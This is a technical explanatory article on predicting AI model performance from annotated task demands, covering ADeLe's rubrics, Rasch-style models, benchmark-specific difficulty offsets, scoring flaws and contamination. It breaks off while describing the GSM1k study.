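# Benchmark-specific difficulty in demand-based predictions of AI performance

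## How task demands are annotated and used to predict AI performance

Demand-based prediction uses ratings of what a task requires to forecast whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model will succeed at it. A rater, human or machine, scores the task for demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of chemistry. A statistical procedure then compares these scores with the AI model's record on other rated tasks. The method is a response to the limits of benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions on which developers report results. A benchmark score is an average over many questions. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that this score cannot be used to make an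 informed estimate for any single problem, even a plainly very easy or very hard one, and that it is a poor guide to performance on other mathematics benchmarks. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which appeared in *Nature* in 2026, is a detailed attempt to address these limits.

The method works across benchmarks only if a rating means the same thing in each. As a hypothetical example, suppose that OmniMath, a benchmark of olympiad mathematics, and SciBench, a benchmark of college-level science problems, each contain an open-ended mathematics question, and that the two questions have identical ratings on every scale. A model attempts each question 100 times, solving the OmniMath question 80 times and the SciBench question 60 times. A forecast based only on the ratings would have given the same success rate for both. One such pair is weak evidence of a problem, since any two questions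 differ in their details. But if SciBench questions were consistently harder than OmniMath questions with the same ratings, the ratings would be missing some source of difficulty associated with the benchmark, and forecasts for a new benchmark could be wrong for the same reason.

### Ability, difficulty and log-odds

Educational testing supplies the vocabulary for this problem. An item is one question or task with a score, usually success or failure. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from that field, puts the ability of a test-taker and the difficulty of an item on a single scale. Its simplest member, the Rasch model, makes success depend only on the gap between them:

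P(success) = logistic(ability − difficulty), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 0.5. An ability one unit above the difficulty gives 0.73, two units above gives 0.88, and one unit below gives 0.27. The gap between ability and difficulty equals ln(p/(1−p)), the log-odds of success. Each extra unit of difficulty lowers the log-odds by one, but the change in percentage depends on the starting point. One unit takes a model from 50% to 27%, but only from 99% to 97%. In the invented case, 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39 and 60% to 0.41, so the SciBench question is harder for that model by 0.98, or about one unit.

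Richer versions let the steepness of the curve vary from item to item, or add a floor for lucky guesses. All versions estimate an item's difficulty from the answers of many test-takers, so they cannot predict performance on an item that nobody has tried. The estimates also depend on who took the test, which is a problem when the test-takers are AI models that developers replace every few months.

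The linear logistic test model, which dates from 1973, avoids the first drawback. It computes an item's difficulty as a weighted sum of the demands that raters have assigned to it, so a new item only has to be rated. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, the *Nature* version of their work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe ADeLe as similar to this model in its use of demands. However, ADeLe gives each AI model a separate ability for each kind of demand, and it estimates those abilities from that AI model's results alone.

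### The ADeLe rubrics

ADeLe has 18 rubrics. Each describes the levels of one demand, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three example items per level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive capabilities and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two, which Zhou and colleagues call extraneous, cover features that make an item harder without increasing its cognitive demands. An item's levels on all the rubrics make up its demand profile.

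The levels are based on human performance. As a guide, an item belongs at level *l* if at least 95% of samples of 10^*l* people would include someone who answers it correctly, so the sample size is 10 for level 1 and 100,000 for level 5. In the knowledge rubrics, the five levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study. The same item can rate high on one scale and low on another. The Sally-Anne test, which asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away, may rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The ratings don't use any AI model's test results. This keeps the scale stable as models improve, but the ratings therefore don't measure how hard an item is for models.

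The two extraneous rubrics and a nineteenth measure concern how people build tests. Atypicality rates how unlikely the item, or something close to it, is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, where a model might have memorised it. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Ten simple additions that count as correct only if all ten are right require no more arithmetic skill than one, but they leave more room for a slip. Unguessability is the percentage chance of getting the item wrong by guessing, so a question with four options scores 75. It has no rubric. An algorithm computes it from the number of options, according to the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

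Rating thousands of items by hand would take too long, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, rate them. In each prompt, they gave the model one rubric and one item, and asked it to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. The table shows the resulting profiles of two items, a medical question about a 58-year-old man and a question about population.

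| Dimension | What the rubric rates | Medical question | Population question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | Finding particular elements in a body of information | 2 | 0 |
| Verbal comprehension | Understanding text | 3 | 1 |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words | 1 | 1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Building new concepts, reasoning by analogy | 0 | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | Telling what helps with the task from what does not | 2 | 2 |
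| Critical thinking processes | Monitoring one's own lines of thought | 2 | 1 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's knowledge | 1 | 1 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Reasoning about others' beliefs and intentions | 0 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | Applying rules and procedures to premises | 3 | 1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities | 2 | 1 |
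| Spatio-physical reasoning | Spatial relations and physical interactions | 0 | 0 |
| Applied sciences | Knowledge of medicine, law, engineering and the like | 5 | 0 |
| Everyday knowledge | What most people pick up in daily life | 0 | 1 |
| Formal sciences | Knowledge of mathematics, logic, computer science | 2 | 1 |
| Natural sciences | Knowledge of physics, chemistry, biology and the like | 4 | 0 |
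| Social sciences and humanities | Knowledge of history, psychology, literature and the like | 0 | 0 |
| Atypicality | How unlikely the item is to have appeared before | 3 | 0 |
| Volume | Time a competent person needs, on a logarithmic scale | 2 | 1 |

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the authors rated 50 items per rubric, 900 in all, with each item rated by three people. Where their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise, they used the majority rating. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers generally regard anything above 0.7 as good. It was lowest for applied-science knowledge, at 0.75. This is decent evidence that people and GPT-4o interpret the rubrics similarly, but the evidence is weaker for any one benchmark, since 50 items spread over 20 benchmarks come to two or three each.

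### The battery

The rated collection, called the ADeLe battery, contains 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks from nine source papers. GPT-4o gave each item 18 ratings, for a total of 289,944 annotations. The authors drew most of the material from the 2024 proceedings of AI conferences, using selection rules that favoured hard items with checkable answers.

The number of benchmarks in ADeLe depends partly on how tasks were grouped. The breakdown by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence shows that 14 of the 20 benchmarks come from only three source papers: AGIEval, LiveBench and TimeBench. TimeBench's collections of questions about time count as six benchmarks, while the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, count as tasks within a single benchmark. The benchmarks also differ greatly in size. MMLU-Pro supplies about a third of all items, and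 LiveBench's language benchmark supplies 29. Any statement about differences between benchmarks in ADeLe therefore depends on these groupings, and for the smallest benchmarks it is based on very few items.

The authors ran 15 language models on the battery. The models ranged from the early Babbage-002, which got 10% of the items right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. Newer models have since superseded all of them.

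### From ratings to abilities

In ADeLe, a model's ability on a dimension is the demand level at which it should succeed half the time. This is hard to estimate because few items make only one demand. The medical question in the table makes 13, so a model that fails it might lack medical knowledge or might have made a logical error.

Zhou and colleagues address this with what they call dominant slices. For a given dimension and level, they keep only the items that have that level on that dimension and no higher level on any other. The population question, for instance, rates 2 for identifying relevant information and at most 2 on every other dimension, so it counts at level 2 for identifying relevant information. The medical question also rates 2 on that dimension but 5 for applied-science knowledge, so it counts only towards the applied-science curve. The rule reduces interference from other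 demands but does not remove it, because an item can have the same top level on several dimensions.

The next step is to compute the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling logistic curve through the points. Levels have equal weight, except that those with fewer than 100 items have less. The fit also includes an artificial point at level 20, where success is assumed to be zero, and this point has half of the total weight. There are no items above level 5, so the curve there depends a good deal on that assumption. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, the slice for natural-science knowledge keeps 3,785 of the 16,108 items, and the curve crosses 50% at 4.3, which is the model's ability on that dimension.

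In practice, ability is calculated as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which also rules out negative values. For a logistic curve with midpoint *a* and steepness *k*, the area is *a* + ln(1 + e^(−*ka*))/*k*. With a steepness of 1 and a midpoint of 4.3, the second term is about 0.01, which is negligible. With the same steepness and a midpoint of 1, it is 0.31, so a weak model's calculated ability can be somewhat above its true 50% point.

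Zhou and colleagues argue that an ability, unlike a benchmark score, does not depend on the mix of items. Llama-3.1-405B averages 62% on its natural-science slice. Repeating the 699 level-5 items 500 times would lower that average to below 40%, but the success rate at level 5 and the ability of 4.3 would not change. The argument is sound for repeated items, but it extends to new items only if they are as hard, on average, as the old ones with the same ratings. Replacing the level-5 items with equally rated items from a harder benchmark would lower the success rate at level 5 and therefore the curve.

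### Predictors that use the ratings

Because abilities and demands are on the same scale, Zhou and colleagues can forecast performance from the differences between them. For each of the 18 dimensions, they compute logistic(ability − demand), which is the Rasch formula with a demand level in place of a difficulty. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has a natural-science ability of 4.3 and the medical question has a demand of 4, which gives logistic(0.3), or 0.57. They then average the 18 results together with the chance of guessing right. The average they found to work best is close to a geometric mean, so a single ability far below its demand can greatly lower the whole forecast.

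Their main predictor is an assessor, their term for a predictor that learns directly from the ratings without using the abilities. It is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, and each AI model has its own forest. The inputs are the 18 demand levels and unguessability. Each tree splits the items by a series of thresholds, such as whether logical reasoning is above 3, until it has small groups with similar ratings. The share of successes in a group is the tree's forecast for that group, and the forest averages the forecasts of its trees. Unlike a fixed formula, a forest can learn how inputs combine, for instance that a high knowledge demand matters more when the answer is hard to guess.

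The inputs don't include the benchmark's name, but a forest can partly reconstruct it from the demand ratings. Benchmarks in the battery have quite distinct profiles, and some hardly overlap with the rest, so a group of items with nearly the same ratings may come mostly from one benchmark. The forest will then learn that benchmark's success rate along with the effect of the demands. Good forecasts on new items from the same benchmarks could reflect either one. The forest did worse on benchmarks outside the training data, which are a harder test.

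Burden and colleagues introduced a different kind of predictor, the measurement layout, in 2023. Its formula includes the comparison of capability and demand, and its unknowns are estimated with Bayesian statistics. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, apply it to 19,535 items from 22 datasets. They use ADeLe-style rubrics for a different set of 18 capabilities, such as working memory and planning. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both rated every item. They dropped two capabilities on which the two models' ratings did not agree and merged the other 16 into eight.

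For each capability that an item calls on, the layout computes a margin:

margin = capability − demand

It then pools the margins into one number, adds an intercept α and applies the logistic function:

P(success) = logistic(α + pooled margin)

The pooling rule expresses a view of how abilities combine. If strength in one makes up for weakness in another, the plain average is right. If the weakest ability is a bottleneck, the minimum is. Prunty and colleagues use a "soft minimum" that lies between the two:

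pooled margin = −(1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τ × margin))

The soft minimum is close to the average of the margins when τ is near zero, and close to the smallest margin when τ is very large. Here τ is set to 1. Suppose an item calls on two capabilities, with margins of +2 and −1, and let α be zero. The average of the margins is 0.5, which gives a success probability of 0.62. The minimum is −1, which gives 0.27. The soft minimum with τ at 1 is −0.36, which gives 0.41.

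Bayesian inference uses this formula to estimate each capability from the observed successes and failures. It starts with a broad prior distribution and gives more weight to values that make those results more likely. This produces a range of plausible values, which stays wide where the items provide little information about the capability.

Raising every capability by one unit and lowering the intercept α by one leaves every forecast the same, so a capable system with a low intercept fits the data as well as a weaker one with a high intercept. The authors tested how well they could recover capabilities using 20 simulated agents whose true capabilities were known. The estimated overall levels had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true ones when each agent had its own intercept, and 0.98 when all agents shared one.

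The formula has no term for the dataset an item comes from, so a spatial puzzle from StepGame and a planning problem from PlanBench get the same probability of success if their demands match. The simulation could not have exposed a fault in this, because the authors generated the artificial answers with the same formula, so the answers contained no dataset-specific differences. They say the simulation shows that the method can recover capabilities if its assumptions hold, but does not show that the assumptions hold.

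### Measuring the quality of a forecast

Two measures recur in this literature, and they assess different qualities of a predictor. Discrimination is how well a predictor ranks the items a model solves above those it fails. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen solved item has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC is easily mistaken for the percentage of correct forecasts. A web article on the project, Microsoft's *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o, and the nearest figure in the 2025 preprint is an AUROC of 0.88.

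Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed success rates: of the items with a forecast near 0.7, the model should solve about 70%. Expected calibration error puts a number on it. Zhou and colleagues sort the forecasts into ten bins of equal width, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. In each bin they take the gap between the average forecast and the observed success rate, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items:

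ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |average forecast − observed rate|

A score of zero on this measure is perfect, but errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, which matters when comparing benchmarks. Suppose a predictor gives 0.7 to equal numbers of items from two benchmarks, and the model solves 80% of the items from the first and 60% from the second. The bin's observed success rate is 70%, so its error is zero, even though the predictions are off by ten percentage points on each benchmark.

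### The assumption

All these predictors treat the demand profile as a sufficient description of an item. For a given AI model,

P(success | demand profile, benchmark) = P(success | demand profile)

In other words, once an item's demand profile is known, knowing which benchmark it comes from does not help predict whether the model will succeed. Zhou and colleagues present this comparability as one of the main advantages of their scales, which are meant to allow the same analysis of items from human exams, items from AI benchmarks and newly designed items.

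The assumption is only that items with the same demand profile are not systematically harder in one benchmark than in another. Benchmarks can still have very different average scores, as long as their demands account for the difference. Two items with the same profile can also differ in difficulty, because 19 numbers cannot capture everything about a question. If the assumption holds, the gap between 80 and 60 successes in the invented case comes from the two particular questions, and such gaps would average out to zero over many equally rated pairs from OmniMath and SciBench.

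## What it means for a benchmark to be harder than its demands imply

An equation in log-odds separates the difficulty that comes with a benchmark from the difficulty that its items' demands explain. For AI model *m* attempting item *i* in benchmark *b*:

log-odds of success = f_m(demands of item *i*) − δ_b − γ_mb − u_i

The first term, f_m, is the log-odds that the demand profile alone implies for that AI model. Any demand-based predictor can supply it, once its forecast is converted to log-odds. The simplest choice is a weighted sum of the demand ratings, which Zhou and colleagues tried as an alternative to their random forest. For GPT-4o on new items from the same benchmarks, the weighted sum reached an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.881 for the random forest.

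The other three terms carry minus signs, so positive values mean a harder item:

- δ_b is the benchmark offset, the extra difficulty that all models meet on benchmark *b*.
- γ_mb is the model-specific benchmark offset, a further difficulty on benchmark *b* for model *m* in particular.
- u_i is the item residual, the difficulty of one item that neither its demands nor its benchmark explains. Residuals average zero within a benchmark, because any common part belongs to δ_b.

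Suppose a model's f_m for a SciBench question is 1.0, which alone would mean a 73% chance of success. If the benchmark offset δ_b is 0.4, the model-specific offset γ_mb is 0.3 and the item residual is −0.2, the log-odds fall to 0.5 and the chance to 62%. Demand-based prediction assumes that δ_b and γ_mb are zero for every benchmark and model, but it allows item residuals of any size.

### What the data can identify

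Test results determine the differences between benchmark offsets but not the offsets themselves, because adding 0.5 to every offset and to every model's f_m leaves all the forecasts unchanged. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point, either by setting one benchmark's offset to zero or by making the offsets average zero. If the offsets average zero, an offset of 0.4 for SciBench means that, at equal demands, it is 0.4 harder than the average benchmark in the analysis. Dropping the hardest benchmark would raise that figure, but the difference between the SciBench and OmniMath offsets would stay the same.

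A difficulty shared by every benchmark in a collection therefore can't be detected from that collection alone. If all the benchmarks used exam-style questions, and such questions were harder for AI models than their ratings imply, f_m would absorb the whole effect. It would show up only when someone applied the predictor to other kinds of tasks.

Data from a single AI model also can't separate a benchmark's general difficulty from that model's particular weakness on it. In the invented example from the previous section, a SciBench question was 0.98 harder for one model than an equally rated OmniMath question. Even if the same gap appeared across hundreds of such pairs, it could mean that SciBench is harder for models in general or that this model is unusually bad at SciBench. The data determine only the sum δ_b + γ_mb, and only relative to other benchmarks.

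Results from several models can separate a benchmark's offset from the model-specific offsets, if the model-specific offsets on each benchmark average zero by convention. If three models have gaps of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1 between SciBench and OmniMath, the average of 1.0 is the difference in benchmark offsets, and very little is specific to any model. If the gaps were 1.0, 0.1 and −0.2, the difference in benchmark offsets would be 0.3, and the remaining 0.7 of the first model's gap would be specific to that model. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, a 2026 paper on explaining question difficulty, makes the similar point that one model's errors on single items reflect both the item's difficulty and that model's weaknesses.

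This limit applies to ADeLe, because Zhou and colleagues analyse each AI model separately. A model's profile therefore stays the same when other models are added or removed, but no single profile or assessor can show whether a benchmark is hard in general. Their data could be used to test this, since all 15 models attempted the same items, but the answer would depend on which models were included. Five of the 15 are Llama models from Meta. If a benchmark were 0.9 harder than its demands imply for those five alone, averaging over all 15 would give an apparent shared offset of 0.3.

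An offset is also hard to separate from the effect of the demands when benchmarks don't overlap in demand level. Suppose that all items in one benchmark are at level 2 and all those in another are at level 4, and that a model's log-odds of success are 1 on the first and −1 on the second. These results fit perfectly if the log-odds fall by one unit per level and there is no offset. They fit equally well if the log-odds fall by half a unit per level and the second benchmark is one unit harder than its demands imply. A few level-2 items in the second benchmark would distinguish the two explanations. This problem occurs in ADeLe, where Date Arithmetic and TimeDial have uniformly low demands while OmniMath and ChemLLMBench have high demands in their own fields.

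### Patterns that resemble an offset

Benchmark-specific difficulty is most often confused with simply having more high-demand items. Suppose a model solves 90% of level-2 items and 40% of level-4 items, whichever benchmark they come from. It scores 80% on a benchmark with 80 items at level 2 and 20 at level 4, and 50% on one with the proportions reversed. The demands explain the whole 30-point gap, so the offset is zero.

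Success may also fall faster with rising demand on one benchmark than on another. Suppose a model's log-odds of success are 1 at level 2 and −1 at level 4 on benchmark A, and 2 and −2 on benchmark B. Its success rates are then 73% and 27% on A, and 88% and 12% on B. B is easier than A at level 2 and harder at level 4, so no single number describes the difference. If 80% of B's items were at level 4 and the rest at level 2, an analyst who had learned the effect of demand from A could reproduce B's overall score with an offset that lowers the log-odds by about 0.5. But with that offset, the analyst would forecast a 62% success rate on B's level-2 items, when the true rate is 88%.

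A few odd items can have a similar effect on an average. Suppose the demands imply 80% success on each of 100 items. The model succeeds 80% of the time on 90 of them but always fails the other ten, perhaps because their answer keys are wrong. Its score is 72%, which looks like an offset of 0.44. Applying that offset to the whole benchmark would make the forecasts eight points too low for the 90 items and 72 points too high for the ten. A true benchmark offset affects most items, so it would shift the median residual as well as the mean.

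Finally, a benchmark may be harder than its demands imply for only one model family. Suppose four developers each have a model that should score 70% given the demands, and three of the models do but the fourth scores 45%. The fourth model's gap is 1.05 in log-odds, so the average gap across the four is 0.26. Applying 0.26 as a shared offset would forecast 64% for every model, which is too low for three of them and too high for the fourth. The averaging convention still gives 0.26 as the estimate of δ_b, so readers need to see the spread across models as well as the average.

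### Difficulty in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The word "difficulty" has another meaning in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a running measure of AI progress that the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the model behind it:

score = logistic(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is a single number for the capability of AI model *m*. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, defined as the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α_b controls how quickly the score rises with capability and reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. These parameters were fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without any information about what the tasks require.

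As in the central equation, adding a constant to every C_m and D_b leaves the scores unchanged. In this formula, so does doubling all the slopes and halving all the capabilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues remove both ambiguities by giving WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which corresponds to about 83% on WinoGrande, and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65, or about 93%. The central equation doesn't need a rule to set the size of its units, because its terms are already in log-odds.

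D_b includes the difficulty that comes from a benchmark's demands. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very advanced mathematics, has a high D_b largely because its problems demand a lot of mathematics, and that alone is no reason to expect a demand-based predictor to fail on it. A benchmark can even have a higher D_b than another and still be easier than its demands imply. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 1, with D_b at 2 for X and 1 for Y. A model with a capability of 1.5 scores 38% on X and 62% on Y, a gap of one unit in log-odds. If the demand ratings imply a gap of 1.3, X is harder than Y in Epoch's sense but about 0.3 easier than its demands imply. The 0.3 figure is approximate because the log-odds of an average score differ from the average of the items' log-odds.

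The errors of Epoch's formula need the same caution. Ho and colleagues found that it underpredicted Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and overpredicted Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise for different abilities. These errors resemble γ_mb, the model-specific benchmark offset, but γ_mb includes only the differences that remain at equal demands. If Claude is good at coding in general and the ratings include a demand for coding, its advantage belongs in f_m instead.

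Epoch's approach is practical because it uses published averages, which are the most detailed results available for many benchmarks. But an average is not enough to determine whether a low score comes from high demands, a benchmark offset or a few broken items.

### Benchmarks as distributions over difficulty

Another account, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), treats each question in a benchmark as a point on a line from easy to hard. A model's score is its average chance of success at those points. If two models are equally good on easy questions but far apart on hard ones, a benchmark of mostly easy questions will give them nearly equal scores.

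They estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks with the Rasch model. For the benchmarks that did not involve agents, 12 language models answered each item up to 32 times. They then rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and measured how far the items would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread. This distance was at least 0.10 for ten of the 25 benchmarks, and 0.164 for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

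They also proved that this unevenness can distort a comparison of two models by at most the distance multiplied by the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty. If that rate is 30 percentage points over the full range, the gap on MATH-500 can differ by at most about five points from its value on an even spread.

Sun and colleagues treat the case in which one benchmark has more hard items than another more exactly. Their account differs from a benchmark offset because they estimate item difficulties from the models' answers, so each difficulty already includes the effect of the demands, any benchmark offset and the item residual. They then rescale each benchmark separately, which removes the offset. If one benchmark has item difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and another has 0, 1 and 2, both become 0, 0.5 and 1. Two benchmarks can therefore have identical difficulty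 distributions in this account even if one is a whole unit harder than its demands imply.

### Psychometric origins

Each part of the central equation has a precedent in educational testing. The oldest is the linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer published in 1973. *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model* gives its formula for the difficulty of an item:

difficulty of item *i* = Σ_j q_ij η_j + c

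Here q_ij is how much of operation *j* the item requires, η_j is the difficulty of that operation, and *c* is a constant that sets the zero point of the scale. This weighted sum is the forerunner of f_m. The central equation lets the effects of the demands differ from one AI model to another, whereas in Fischer's model they are the same for every test-taker. It also replaces the single constant *c* with a separate constant for each benchmark, δ_b. Later work extended the approach to the properties of test-takers, in a family of models that *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces from Fischer to a general framework by De Boeck and Wilson in 2004.

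Fischer's model has no item residual, so it assumes that the listed features explain difficulty completely. This is nearly always false, even for good features. In *Exploring the Influence of Item Characteristics in a Spatial Reasoning Task*, the difficulties computed from item features correlated at 0.94 with those estimated freely from the answers, but a statistical test still decisively rejected the model. Such a misfit is therefore not evidence of a benchmark offset, since ordinary differences between items are enough to produce it.

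Adding a random error for each item deals with this problem, and it also changes how certain the other estimates are. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* compares models with and without these errors on puzzles in which people continue a series of numbers. The item errors had a standard deviation of about 1.0 in log-odds. Including them added one parameter and greatly improved the fit, but it also multiplied the standard errors of the feature effects by about five to eight. The effect of one feature, the need to grasp a simple succession, was 0.35 with a standard error of 0.07 in the model without item errors. With item errors, it was 0.37 with a standard error of 0.58, which is indistinguishable from zero. The benchmark an item belongs to is also a feature of the item, so an analysis that leaves out the item errors u_i will make benchmark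 offsets look much more precise than they are.

The term γ_mb comes from testlet models. A testlet is a group of items that share some material, such as six questions on one reading passage. A student who knows the passage's subject will do better on all six than expected from their general ability, so testlet models give each student a separate effect for each passage. These effects average zero over students, just as model-specific offsets average zero over AI models. Because the six answers share an effect, they are not independent evidence of general ability, and six correct answers on a familiar passage indicate less about it than six correct answers on unrelated questions. Zhou and colleagues discuss the closely related bifactor model, which has one general factor for all items and further factors for groups of items. They compare the group factors to their capability dimensions. If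 the groups were benchmarks, the group factors would correspond to γ_mb.

Model-specific effects can also occur on individual items. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that under the Rasch model, an AI model with higher overall ability has a better chance on every item. Its alternative places AI models and items in a shared space, where the distance between a model and an item helps determine the log-odds of a correct answer. In the central equation, γ_mb includes the part of these interactions shared across a benchmark. The item-specific remainder has no separate term, and it can't be distinguished from u_i in data from one model.

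Differential item functioning means that an item is harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal ability. Detecting it requires matching the groups on ability before comparing their success rates. Likewise, benchmarks must be matched on their items' demands before a lower score on one can be evidence of an offset. The effects can be large for AI models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares English items with their counterparts in other languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of items functioned differently from the English versions, and difficulties shifted by an average of 1.14 in log-odds. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the figures were 32% and 1.50.

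Those shifts are absolute values, covering items that became relatively easier as well as harder, so their sum is not an offset for a language. They are also measured relative to anchor items, which analysts use to put the two languages on one scale. Anchors are necessary because a shift common to every item is indistinguishable from a difference in ability. Demand-based prediction has the same problem, with f_m in place of ability.

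The last precedent is linking error. Testing agencies often need to put two forms of an exam on one scale. They do this by adding a constant to one form's item difficulties, and they usually estimate that constant from items that appear in both forms. The constant corresponds to the difference between two benchmarks' offsets. Benchmarks rarely share items, but they can be linked by giving both to the same AI models. Sun and colleagues use this kind of link when they write new items for an existing benchmark. They hold the abilities of their 12 models fixed and estimate only the new item's difficulty, which places it on the old scale.

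A link is uncertain because a different selection of items would have given a different constant. With *n* items and independent residuals, the standard error from this source is roughly

standard deviation of item residuals / √*n*

and testing more models does not reduce it. If residuals in ADeLe were as large as in the number-series study, the standard error of the offset would be about 0.19 for LiveBench's language benchmark, with its 29 items, and about 0.01 for MMLU-Pro, with more than 5,000. An apparent offset of 0.2 would then be unremarkable for the language benchmark and very strong evidence of a real difference for MMLU-Pro, provided that f_m was right about the demands.

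## Why tasks with the same annotations can differ in real difficulty

A real benchmark offset must come from a factor that affects success but isn't captured by the demand ratings, and that is more common in one benchmark than in others. If it were equally common in all benchmarks, the predictor would absorb it into the effect of the demands. Researchers have documented five such causes: demands with no rubric, faulty scoring, memorised items, test conditions, and the selection of items that models fail. All five can operate even when every rating is accurate. Random rating errors can also create an apparent offset without any real difference in difficulty.

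### Demands that the rubrics leave out

ADeLe's rubrics cover only text, and most of its items require a single answer to a single question. None of the 18 scales rates how hard it is to operate a web browser or recover from a failed command. A benchmark that required these skills would be harder than its ratings indicate.

τ²-Bench, which tests AI agents in simulated customer service, shows how easily a rater can miss a demand. *Agentic CLEAR* (2026) compares the benchmark's own criteria for success with criteria that an automatic system wrote from the task descriptions alone. In many of the tasks the right response is to refuse the customer's request, but the generated criteria rewarded carrying it out. These were grading criteria and not demand ratings, but an ADeLe rater who saw only the request would lack the same information. They might rate the work of changing a booking, for example,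 and miss the need to notice that the rules forbid it. Whether a model refuses also depends on its inclinations, so the effect will differ between models. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on ADeLe by measuring such propensities as well as abilities.

Poor wording also has no rubric. *BenchMarker* (2026) identifies writing flaws in multiple-choice questions and estimates the questions' difficulty from models' answers. In AQuA, a set of algebra word problems that supplied 203 ADeLe items, 44% of questions had two or more flaws. Their estimated difficulty was 0.24, compared with −0.25 for the rest. The comparison doesn't control for demands, so harder content may explain some of the gap.

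Unusual formats probably lower weak models' scores the most. Zhou and colleagues found that the fitted curves of early models start well below 100% even at demand level 0. They attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow instructions, which no rubric covers.

### Faulty scoring

A recorded success depends on the scorer as well as the model. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, automated tests decide whether a model's fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests rejected correct fixes over details that the description left open. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`,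 so a working solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

A demand rater reads the task description, so requirements missing from it don't affect the ratings. OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but it audited only tasks that o3 struggled with, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of SWE-bench Verified.

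Wrong answer keys also make a benchmark look harder, and they lower strong models' scores the most in log-odds. Suppose that 10% of keys are wrong and that models always fail those items. A model that should score 90% then scores 81%, a loss of 0.75 in log-odds, while one that should score 30% scores 27%, a loss of 0.15. A single benchmark offset can't describe both losses. Lenient graders make a benchmark look easier, especially for models whose wrong answers are convincing.

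Errors in answer keys can also spread between benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks had copied mistakes from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro unchanged. How often such errors occur is hard to measure from test results alone. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) flags items that generally stronger models are no more likely to answer correctly. Using Qwen3 models, it flagged 56% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 8% of MATH, a set of competition problems. However, the rate for GSM8K ranged from 4% to 28% depending on the models used, so a flagged item is worth inspecting but may not be faulty.

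### Memorised items

If a question was in a model's training data, the model may recall the answer instead of working it out. The benchmark then looks easier than its demands imply, but only for models trained on it.

In the classic test of this, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) re-created GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Their version, GSM1k, contained problems that no model could have seen. Human annotators wrote each problem after reading three GSM8K examples with the same estimated number of solution steps. Other annotators then solved the problems independently, and the team dropped any on which the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check, and 1,375 of those passed a further quality audit. The team then discarded problems until the sizes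 of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

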